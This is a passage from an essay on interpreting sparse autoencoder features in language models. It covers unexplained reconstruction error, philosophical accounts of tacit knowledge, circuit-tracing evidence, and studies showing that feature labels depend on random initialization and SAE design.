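Engels and colleagues gave the name "dark matter" to the part of each activation that an SAE fails to rebuild, and that no label therefore describes. They studied it in two Gemma models and a Llama model, using about 247,000 activations from general text. For each activation x and its reconstruction x̂, they split the error into two parts:

x − x̂ = Bx + c + r

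B is a table of weights and c is an offset, and the researchers chose both to predict the error from the activation as well as possible. The linear error is Bx + c, and the nonlinear error is r. If the SAE is simply missing some features, they should show up mainly in the linear error, because each is a direction in x.

Depending on the SAE, the linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. It shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that larger dictionaries were learning some of the missing features. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features per token was fixed. A better encoder also barely reduced the nonlinear part. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

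The network therefore appears to use the nonlinear error, and labels may never be able to describe it, though the evidence on labels is mixed. Engels and colleagues examined the error from one dictionary by training a new SAE on each part of it. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its labels were about five percentage points less accurate. These differences are small if the nonlinear part cannot be put into words. But decent label scores are weak evidence here, because Shi and colleagues found that SAEs with random or nearly random directions scored 0.87 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

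Later work suggests that what an SAE leaves unexplained depends partly on the range of text it has to cover. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma model, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. Some of what the general-purpose SAEs left out was therefore missing only because they had to cover other subjects too, but specialization did not explain the nonlinear part.

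A nonlinear quantity can be easy to put into words. The area of a rectangle, for example, is a nonlinear function of its length and width. An SAE can only add up directions, so if a model multiplied two quantities or arranged a concept along a curve, the SAE might leave an error even if the concept was simple. Nobody has shown that the nonlinear error consists of such things, and some of it could come from the SAE's imperfect encoder. Shi and colleagues also warn that a predictable pattern in the error and the error's apparent minimum are different properties, so evidence about one does not explain the other.

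### From unlabelled to unsayable

The inexpressibility view holds that a network has learned some things that no description could convey to any reader. A failed label is evidence only about one short description that one explainer wrote after seeing a few dozen passages. To argue from failed labels to the inexpressibility view, its supporters need a further premise about the limits of either descriptions or readers.

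There are far more possible patterns of feature activity than short labels to describe them. Suppose a feature is either active or inactive on each of 1,000 passages, which allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. If a label can have up to 100 characters from an alphabet of 30, there are fewer than 2⁴⁹¹ possible labels, so at most one pattern in 2⁵⁰⁹ can have a label of its own.

This is a good argument against expecting a short label for every pattern, but a trained network's features are the results of finite calculations, not patterns picked at random. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, a feature consists of 2,304 encoder weights, an offset, and perhaps a threshold. Anyone with a copy of the model could use these numbers to work out exactly when the feature is active, so every SAE feature has an exact description that would fit in a short booklet.

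A supporter of the strong claim can fairly reply that a booklet of numbers does not put anything into words, because nobody could read it and know what to expect. But the claim is then about readers, and it is true only if no reader could learn to use any description of the feature, even with unlimited training and time. People may have such limits. A rat presumably could not learn to turn left at every prime-numbered junction in a maze, and some of a network's concepts could be as far beyond us. But that would have to be shown for a particular concept, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts did learn them.

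A supporter of this view would also have to show that there is a concept to learn. A feature that no reader can predict might be noise, so the supporter needs evidence that it does something definite in the network. Such evidence usually gives readers the start of a description. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair of nullspace features to see whether it did anything, the model's next-token predictions became more certain, and the pair then had a label.

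## Whether there is knowledge for a label to state

The label for Sun and colleagues' pair of nullspace features describes something that happens in the network, but this does not show that the network knows how unsure it is about the next token, or knows anything else. All four views of labels concern what a model knows or has learned. If a network has no knowledge, a perfect label could still describe how the network works, as a circuit diagram describes a doorbell, but it could not state what the network knows.

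### Sieves, typists and a comet

Collins thinks we should mostly not speak of tacit knowledge in neural networks. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes him as writing that what is not explicit knowledge is mostly "just the way the world unfolds". He lists neural nets with cats, dogs, paint sprayers, trees and sieves, and thinks "mechanism" is a better word for most of what goes on in them. He also argues that tacit knowledge makes sense only in contrast to explicit knowledge. A sieve can sort stones but can't know anything explicitly, so by his argument we shouldn't credit it with tacit knowledge either.

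This argument is harder to apply to a language model, which produces sentences that people read as explicit statements. Collins could reply that the model only turns some strings into others, and that its readers supply the meaning. He says much the same of cats and dogs. That may be right, but it needs a separate argument, because the reason for denying knowledge to a sieve was that it produces nothing explicit.

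Collins also has a much looser definition of knowledge. In an email that Thornton quotes in a blog post, *Not a review of Collins’ Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins explains that his book starts by treating knowledge as whatever you have when you can do something and lack when you can't. By this definition, even a sieve has the knowledge to sort stones. Collins distinguishes people from sieves only when he gets to collective tacit knowledge, which depends on life in a society. A language model would also know things in this loose sense, but we would learn from that only that it has certain abilities.

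Thornton thinks that Collins, like anyone who tries to explain tacit knowledge, faces a dilemma, because knowledge no longer seems tacit once people can put it into words, but something they can't put into words may not be knowledge. In Thornton's view, Collins fails to capture the knowledge because he studies tasks instead of how a person grasps them. For example, a description of the process of typing could fit a skilled typist who may have tacit knowledge of where the keys are, a beginner who has to look for them, and a robot that knows nothing.

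Half of this dilemma does not apply to labels, because they put things into words only for researchers and leave any tacit knowledge in the network unchanged. The other half is more serious. Thornton points out that when comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, its motion fitted a pattern that Newtonian physics roughly describes, but no knowledge guided it. The label "Arabic script" might likewise accurately describe a regularity in a network that has no knowledge.

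### One inner state behind many performances

A different tradition gives "tacit" a more exact meaning. The linguist Noam Chomsky suggested that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar, which guides what they say even though they can't state the rules. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed that someone tacitly knows a rule if one inner state is the common cause of all the performances that the rule covers.

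Evans used an artificial language with 100 sentences, each joining one of ten predicates (*F* to *O*) to one of ten names (*a* to *j*). If *a* stands for John and *F* for being bald, *Fa* means that John is bald. Suppose two systems translate this language into English. One looks up each sentence in a list of 100 translations. The other has an entry for each name and predicate, and a procedure for combining a name's entry with a predicate's.

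The two systems give the same translation of every sentence, so nobody could tell them apart by asking for translations. But if someone opens them up and erases a single entry, they fail differently. A third system, which has two entries for each name and uses one with the predicates *F* to *J* and the other with *K* to *O*, falls in between:

| System | Entries that involve *a* | Sentences lost if one of them is erased |
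|---|---|---|
| List | Ten whole sentences | 1 |
| Divided rule | Two entries for the name | 5 |
| Rule | One entry for the name | 10 |

Only the last system uses a single state for everything it does with *a*, so only it tacitly knows the rule that *a* stands for John in all ten sentences. The list conforms to the rule without tacitly knowing it. The divided system tacitly knows two narrower rules, each covering five sentences. A system can therefore pass Evans and Davies's test for one pattern and fail it for a slightly broader one.

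Dennett used "tacit" differently. His example was a chess program that brought its queen out early, although no part of it encoded a rule to do so. If those moves had no common cause inside the program, then on Davies's account it only conformed to the rule, while Dennett would have said that it represented the rule tacitly.

Some experiments on features resemble the test of erasing an entry. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted their Arabic feature during a short passage, the model got worse at predicting every Arabic token in it, as expected if the feature were a common cause of those predictions. But a second feature was active on some Arabic text where the first was not, so for Arabic as a whole, the model may be more like the system with the divided rule.

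### Rival rules for the same behaviour

In 1970, W. V. O. Quine objected to Chomsky that many sets of rules can fit the same behaviour, and that if a speaker has not explicitly represented any of them, it is unclear what makes one set the one that guides the speaker. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of an image network that tells cats from dogs. Its behaviour might fit the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat equally well.

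A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would help show which rule better fits the network's behaviour. But more pictures would not distinguish a rule from a complete list of correct answers, because both give the same answer for every picture. Evans and Davies reply to Quine that the difference lies inside the system, where researchers can intervene. If changing one state changes all the answers that a rule covers and no others, there is good reason to think the system uses something like that rule rather than a list.

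This answers Quine about how the system organizes its behaviour, but it doesn't settle how to word the rule, which is the problem he raised about translation. In Evans's language, a speaker whose entry for *a* was erased would lose the same ten sentences whether the entry meant "John" or "a stage in the life of John".

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. She explains his three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin. The first condition, semantic description, is that the network's inputs and outputs represent something. Budding thinks it reasonable to say that language models meet it, because their inputs and outputs are sequences of words that conventionally refer to things.

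The main condition is causal systematicity. All prompts about the Eiffel Tower, however phrased, should lead to "Paris" through one common mechanism, and all prompts about the Brandenburg Gate should lead to "Berlin" through another. A network that had memorized a separate answer for each prompt would not meet this condition. The remaining condition, which Davies calls syntactic structure, is that the network's representations of similar inputs share some property that causes the same mechanism to process them.

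Davies himself denied that networks of this general kind meet the last condition. They represent a word by a pattern of activity that changes with its context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" may share no identical pattern. Budding replies that Davies's account doesn't require an identical pattern. In language models, words with similar meanings have activations that are close together, and she argues that this is enough for the network to recognize similar inputs and process them in similar ways.

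Closeness does not guarantee a common mechanism, since a network could process two neighbouring points differently. SAEs suggest another reply to Davies, which stays nearer to his original condition. Suppose the activation for "coffee" is (5, 2, 0) in one phrase and (5, 0, 3) in the other. The two patterns differ but have the same value along the first direction, so a later part of the network that used only this direction would respond to both in the same way. A feature could therefore be the shared property that Davies thought was missing, provided the network uses the feature's direction.

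Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022) on the language model GPT-J. They disrupted the model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer completed the sentence with "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle layers had a large effect. The researchers then changed the weights of one such layer to connect the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The new answer mostly carried over to paraphrases, and the model's answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same.

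One would expect these results if the researchers had changed a common cause instead of one line in a list. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) adds in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the edited model advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower.

However, he also reports that the edit worked in only one direction. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not answer "The Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could normally give that answer. The state that Meng and colleagues changed therefore seems to produce a narrower pattern than the fact would cover, in which a mention of the tower leads to a city. In Evans's terms, this is closer to the divided rule than to the single one.

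Budding also acknowledges that Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work and found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits where the tracing had located the fact. The tracing may therefore not reliably find the common cause, which could be spread over several layers. Budding calls the evidence for tacit knowledge preliminary.

### What Budding leaves open

Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge in Davies's sense should be called knowledge. Philosophers often take knowledge to involve belief, and someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France needs some concept of a country and a capital. A speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to express it. The speaker may also use the internal state behind the rule only to produce and understand sentences, but could use a belief about Paris to plan a holiday, win a quiz or correct a map.

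Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes two ways to interpret the rules in a theory of what sentences mean. The rules may give the content of speakers' implicit beliefs, or they may describe speakers' dispositions, broadly their dispositions to form beliefs. Experiments like Meng and colleagues' show how a model's answers change when its weights change, so they support claims about dispositions more directly than claims about beliefs. To show that the model has a belief, one would also need to show that it uses the same state for many different purposes.

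Much of the disagreement about labels can continue without the word "knowledge". The reporting view requires an inner state whose content a label could state, and a common cause is a good candidate. Someone who holds the projection view can accept that this state exists and still deny that the English phrase describes it accurately.

Following Davies, Budding does not require that anyone be able to describe the common cause. A network could therefore tacitly know something for which there is no label, as the inexpressibility view holds. But she points out that whether a structure can be described depends partly on the observer's concepts, and that technical vocabulary may describe a structure that everyday language does not fit. This is close to the practice-relative view.

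### From a topic to a claim

Even if a feature is a common cause, its label may not express anything that could be known. Grindrod's example, "references to salt in various contexts", names a topic, which is neither true nor false. Nobody can know "salt" in the way they know that the soup needs salt. Chalmers would call this the difference between a concept and a proposition, which can be true or false. He also distinguishes a proposition from the attitude someone takes to it. A cook might believe, fear or suppose that the soup needs salt.

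Chalmers thinks that to understand what an AI system is doing, we need to know which concepts are active, which propositions it represents, and what attitudes it has toward them. The concepts *kill* and *humans* might be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is clear, a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

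Some labels are closer to a claim than "salt" is. Chalmers mentions a feature for code being unsafe, which may correspond to a proposition. But he thinks SAEs are better suited to concepts than to propositions, since no dictionary could have a feature for every proposition. If a model knew of 10,000 people and 10,000 places, there would be 100 million propositions of the form "this person lives in this place", about three times the number of features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary.

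A model must therefore be able to combine concepts, and a list of labels does not show how it has combined them. Suppose one text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France, and another swaps the countries. The features labelled "Greg", "Maria", "Italy" and "France" could be active for both texts, so someone who saw only the labels could not tell who lived where. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who found that when a model connects a name with a country, the representations of the two share values in a particular part of the activation space. A probe that measures this can recover "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations, but it works only for the kinds of names and relations that the researchers chose in advance.

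Chalmers's long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning and assigns a probability of 0.8 to the proposition that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. It then adopts the goal of making that move and makes it. A log of feature labels for the same moment might contain "chess", "queen" and "winning", but these labels would be just as accurate if the program expected to lose.

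Chalmers uses two kinds of evidence to work out which attitudes a system has: information (what a state correlates with) and use (what the state causes). The standard labeling pipeline relies mainly on information, while steering provides evidence about use. Neither is usually enough alone, and attitudes have to be worked out together. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating in a 72-degree room may have a faulty sensor that registers 60 degrees, or it may have a target of 75. The action is the same in both cases, so we can explain it only if we know both the temperature the thermostat registers and its target.

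Chalmers is willing to apply this framework to thermostats because the "generalized" attitudes he proposes do not require a mind. This avoids the objection that models can't have beliefs because they have no minds, but it does not refute Collins, since a thermostat could have such attitudes and still be a mere mechanism.

Other researchers look for directions connected with truth instead of topics. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) searches for a range of directions that should each affect whether a model behaves truthfully about factual propositions. Such a direction would be closer to an attitude than "salt" is, because it would affect how the model treats a proposition. But a researcher would still have to find out which proposition the model was treating as true.

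### From Dallas to Austin

The case for saying that a model knows a fact is stronger when researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done something similar, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

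To find out, the researchers built a more readable substitute for the model. It replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. They labelled the features that mattered for this answer, grouped related ones, and traced how the groups affected one another. In the substitute, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

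Since the substitute might work differently from the original, Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but the features that promote saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for capitals left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

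This last result is hard to explain if the model had memorized "Austin" as the answer to a question about Dallas. It is also stronger evidence for the labels than steering the model towards a topic, because the researchers fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects. If the features labelled "California" had only made the model talk about California, it might have answered with "Los Angeles" or "beaches". Instead, they led it to the right answer for California to the question it was already working on.

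In this account, the proposition "Dallas is in Texas" corresponds to a connection through which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, so no feature needs the proposition as its label. A reader with a complete list of labels could find "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" and still not know that the model connects the first two. To describe this kind of knowledge, researchers have to describe how features affect one another, because a label covers only a single feature.

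The evidence still falls short of Davies's standard. Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut to the answer operated alongside the two steps, so the route through Texas was not the only cause. They also tested only questions about capitals. To show that the model relies on a single internal state whenever it uses the fact that Dallas is in Texas, researchers could weaken the connection between Dallas and Texas and ask which state Dallas is in, who governs that state and which states border it. The model should get worse at all of these questions but still answer the same ones about Houston.

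Lindsey and colleagues also say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. Even in these cases, they captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

The Dallas experiment also does not show whether the model treats "Dallas is in Texas" as true or only goes along with what the text seems to assume. Researchers could test this by asking the model to suppose that Dallas is in California and then to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model that can separate supposition from belief should answer "Sacramento" and go back to "Austin" once the supposition is dropped. If the connection from Dallas to Texas remained in place throughout and the model set it aside only for the supposition, there would be good reason to say that the model takes Dallas to be in Texas.

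## Whether labels depend on the model or on the tools

The features labelled "Dallas" and "Texas" came from one trained transcoder. If Lindsey and colleagues had trained another on the same model, they might have found different features and written different labels. Researchers can measure how much the tools matter by changing either the model or the tools while keeping the other fixed. If labels reflect what a model has learned, they should get much worse when the model has learned nothing, and two dictionaries for one model should lead to roughly the same labels, but neither has to be true on the projection view.

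### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, changed the model. They used Pythia, a family of language models built for research, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions:

| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
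| Trained | Left the model as it was |
| Randomized | Replaced all weights with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Randomized except embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained tables that turn tokens into numbers and back |
| Initial | Used the weights from before training |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it occurred |

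They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model write the labels, and scored them mainly by fuzzing, which tests whether a label picks out the right tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the random networks overlapped those for the trained one, and the control scored close to chance. However, the random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

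The control helps explain the result. In a random network, the word "tasks" always enters as the same list of numbers. Suppose that each word's list is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where z gives their activities. Multiplying x by a matrix of random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same features in new directions. An SAE can therefore still find them, although the network has learned nothing. In the control, no feature can respond to "tasks" because the word enters as a different list each time. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks may make their inputs look sparser than they were, and leave open which explanation matters more.

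Some labels for the random networks are accurate. One feature is active on "tasks", and its label mentions tasks, responsibilities and jobs. Another is most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". That meaning comes almost entirely from the explainer, since the passages have only the string "Stark" in common.

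A good label score is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything. The label "tasks" correctly describes activity in the random network, but the network hasn't learned the word, just as a telephone line can carry a word without learning it. The result does not show that labels for trained models are false, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

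They did find a difference in how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, while in the random networks it generally stayed low. The random networks' labels also tended to get worse as the spread increased, whereas some features of the trained model were active on many different tokens and still had labels that fitted well. A label that correctly groups many different words is therefore better evidence of learning than one that names a single word. The Golden Gate Bridge feature provides this better kind of evidence, because it responds to Greek sentences about the bridge and to photographs of it.

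Karvonen and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random networks in their chess experiments, where SAEs recovered almost nothing about the board from a random network. Heap and colleagues think language is a special case because its concepts are rare in text in much the way SAEs are designed for. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in this way.

Random networks also cannot reproduce the way a trained model uses a feature. They predict so badly that researchers learn nothing about prediction by replacing the networks' activations with an SAE's reconstruction. So when Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic feature from a trained model's activations, they got evidence that they could not have gotten from a random network.

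### A random dictionary for a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model but made part of the SAE random (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B along with three restricted kinds. In the first, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the third, the encoder stayed random, so training could adjust only the dictionary and the thresholds at which features became active.

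On a test where guessing gives 0.5, labels for one common SAE design scored 0.90 on average. When the SAE's directions were held near their starting values, the average was 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general.

However, the dictionaries that scored 0.88 were far from random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting value, so it can still learn a lot. The encoder was also free to learn. Because labels are based on the passages that activate a feature, and the encoder determines which passages those are, the random encoder is the more relevant comparison. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Label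 scores therefore detect whether the encoder has learned something, but they are a poor guide to whether the dictionary direction has.

This matters for steering, which uses the feature's direction. Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether they could edit a fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving the city's language as French. SAEs with directions held near their starting values did as well as ordinary ones, scoring up to 0.78 compared with about 0.73. But the test first trains a selector to choose which features to swap, so some of the success may come from the selector. Steering with a single feature chosen by its label alone would be a stricter test.

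### Two dictionaries for one model

Even an ordinary SAE starts from random values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, varying only those starting values. They matched the features of one SAE to those of the other and counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and dictionaries of about 33,000 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B and dictionaries of 131,000 features. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

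Features found in more of the dictionaries had better labels on average, but some found in only one also had high-scoring labels. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its closest available match in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages, and the two features' directions had a similarity of only 0.10.

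This doesn't suggest that the label about court citations is false, since the other SAE may have spread the same information over several features, as SAEs did with facts about the chessboard. But two teams could study the same model with the same method and publish lists of labels that differ in more than half their entries. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of the features the model really uses.

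How much the dictionaries disagree depends on choices unrelated to the model. They shared fewer features when they were larger and more when they were trained longer. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than those with TopK, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries with that penalty had found over 90% of features in common.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each feature of one SAE in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but most features reappeared either in nearly all the SAEs or in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the model, dictionary size and matching rule were different.

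The model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs. Removing a random set of them made the predictions much worse than removing four times as many unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5%. The researchers removed more of the unstable features because those are active less often. Labels for unstable features used the word "substring" more often than labels for stable ones (38.9% against 11.3%) and "phrase" less often (4.1% against 32.0%). GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the label alone with 88% accuracy.

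Labels about spelling or punctuation are therefore more likely than labels about phrases or meanings to depend on the SAE's random initialization. Labels for random networks were also mostly about single words or pieces of words, which is a second reason to be cautious about labels of this kind.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features are not simply noise, because their directions lie mostly in the same smaller region of the activation space in each SAE. Each SAE just divides that region differently. The dense features that could represent position and uncertainty by their sum and difference are a similar case. For such features, a label for the whole region might be more reliable than labels for its parts. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several SAEs and built new dictionaries from the ones most likely to recur. After brief further training, these dictionaries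 reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs.

### Blue squares

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's basic features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define these "canonical" units as a unique, complete set whose members have no smaller parts. They tested completeness by moving features between GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, the smaller one had been missing something. If the reconstruction got worse, the added feature duplicated something the smaller dictionary already represented.

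Larger dictionaries contained both kinds of feature, so the smaller ones were incomplete. But some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones, which suggests that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes in three colours. A dictionary can describe all nine coloured shapes with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, or with nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

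The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles, and a blue square has one unit of each. Two separate features then have activities that add up to 2, while a single "blue square" feature needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41. An SAE with enough features will therefore tend to learn the combination even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

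Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. The second SAE broke a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These three parts would also fit Max Planck, so something else must distinguish Einstein if the model can tell the two men apart. The result still shows that a feature with a clear label can have parts with clear labels.

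"Blue", "square" and "blue square" can all be correct labels, but they suggest different things about what the model does. If later parts of the network respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, then "blue", but not "blue square", names a common cause in Evans and Davies's sense. Choosing a dictionary size cannot determine whether the network responds this way. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

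Some SAEs are meant to keep both levels, with "blue" above "blue square" in a hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such SAEs on images and found that they often broke the hierarchy, because a specific feature tended to weaken or switch off the general one. For example, a feature for tennis should be active whenever a feature for tennis rackets is.

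### Lukewarm water

The design of an SAE also limits which features it can learn. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each design works well only if the model arranges its concepts in a particular way. A ReLU feature is active when its weighted sum is above zero, so a flat boundary separates the activations that switch it on from those that do not. A concept can have a ReLU feature to itself only if such a boundary separates it from everything else. TopK compares the features with one another and can separate concepts that lie at different angles.

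A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a model uses two numbers to represent water temperature, and puts lukewarm halfway between cold and hot. The SAE has the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and could also use d₃ = (0.71, 0.71):

| Water | Activation | Features active with ReLU | Feature active with TopK, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | (2, 0) | d₁ at 2 | d₁ at 2 |
| Lukewarm | (1, 1) | d₁ at 1 and d₂ at 1 | d₃ at 1.41 |
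| Hot | (0, 2) | d₂ at 2 | d₂ at 2 |

No ReLU feature can be active on lukewarm water alone. Lukewarm is halfway between cold and hot, so any weighted sum for it, with or without an offset, is the average of the sums for the other two. If that average is above zero, at least one of the other sums must be at least as high. The sparsity penalty would be lower with d₃, which gives an activity of 1.41 instead of 2, but a ReLU encoder cannot activate d₃ only for lukewarm water. TopK can, because d₃ has the highest score for lukewarm water, (1, 1), while either d₁ or d₂ scores higher than d₃ for each of the other two.

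An explainer would label the ReLU features something like "cold or lukewarm water" and "hot or lukewarm water", and only the TopK dictionary would have the label "lukewarm water". A reader of the ReLU labels might wrongly conclude that the model has no separate representation of lukewarm water. The ReLU dictionary represents it by activating both features together, but no single label describes that combination. The design therefore limits what one label can describe more than it limits what the whole dictionary can represent.

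TopK has a different weakness, because it activates the same number of features, K, for every input. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that models represent truth along a single direction but days of the week in a plane, so a K large enough for the days may be larger than necessary for truth. ReLU can vary the number of active features from input to input. In experiments on artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions, and a new design that allowed for both problems found some of the missed concepts.

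Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to show how much an autoencoder's design can affect which features it finds. They built activations in a 100-dimensional space from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which chooses the largest activities across a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input, closely matched only three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three designs found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

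Less obvious choices matter too. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that when an SAE's encoder has to reuse the dictionary directions, as in the earlier example where the reconstruction came out at twice the correct size, training pushes features that are active together towards right angles. It also shows that giving the encoder more freedom lets these features overlap. A more basic choice is whether to treat concepts as directions. Bhalla and colleagues contrast this with dictionaries of points, which rebuild an activation as a weighted average of those points. Lukewarm would then be halfway between the points for cold and hot.

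This partly supports the projection view, because the tools affect which features there are to label before an explainer sees any passages. But the label "cold or lukewarm water" is still true of its feature, and it would be false if the model arranged temperatures differently.

### Labels from effects and from weights

Researchers can also keep the SAE and change how they describe its features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on inputs with labels based on effects on output for a sample of 100 features. The two labels were clearly related for all but 13 features, but a reader with only one label would often have missed information in the other.

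Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features without using any passages of text. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's vector for each input token, which shows which words tend to switch the feature on. They also compare its dictionary direction with the weights that score possible next tokens, which shows which words it promotes. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the promoted tokens include "your" and its equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. For another, they include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". A third promotes "ex", "EX" and "exh", which share a spelling rather than a meaning.

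Using three measures of whether a feature's ten or hundred strongest tokens belong together, they classified about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B as having a coherent set. These shares depend on the cutoffs, which they set at each measure's median for a single layer. The share of that layer's features passing all three would be 12.5% if the measures were unrelated and 50% if they always agreed. The result therefore doesn't show that three quarters of features have no describable effect.

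The changes between layers are more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers promoted a coherent set of tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. The reverse was true of the tokens that activate features, which often formed coherent sets in the early layers but very rarely did after the first third of the model. Input and output labels may therefore disagree partly because features at different depths have different functions. Input labels are likely to be more useful for early features, and output labels for late ones.

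Liu and Deng then switched off features that promoted a coherent set, each on the passage that activated it most, and compared the effect with that of switching off a feature without such a set. In 88–100% of the pairs, depending on the layer, the feature with a coherent set had the larger effect on the score of the token they expected. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 points for these features and at most 0.13 for the others. Liu and Deng's descriptions thus predict effects on the model and, unlike those in the BERT study, do not depend on a sample of text. They still depend on the SAE, because another SAE might not have learned the same direction.

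Some features may have no good description in terms of tokens. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, works by comparing a query vector at one position with key vectors at other positions. Liu and Deng also calculate how much a feature changes the queries and keys in the next layer. Such a feature could affect which earlier positions the model draws information from without promoting any particular word, so a label based only on inputs or promoted tokens would miss its role.

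### Changing the model on purpose

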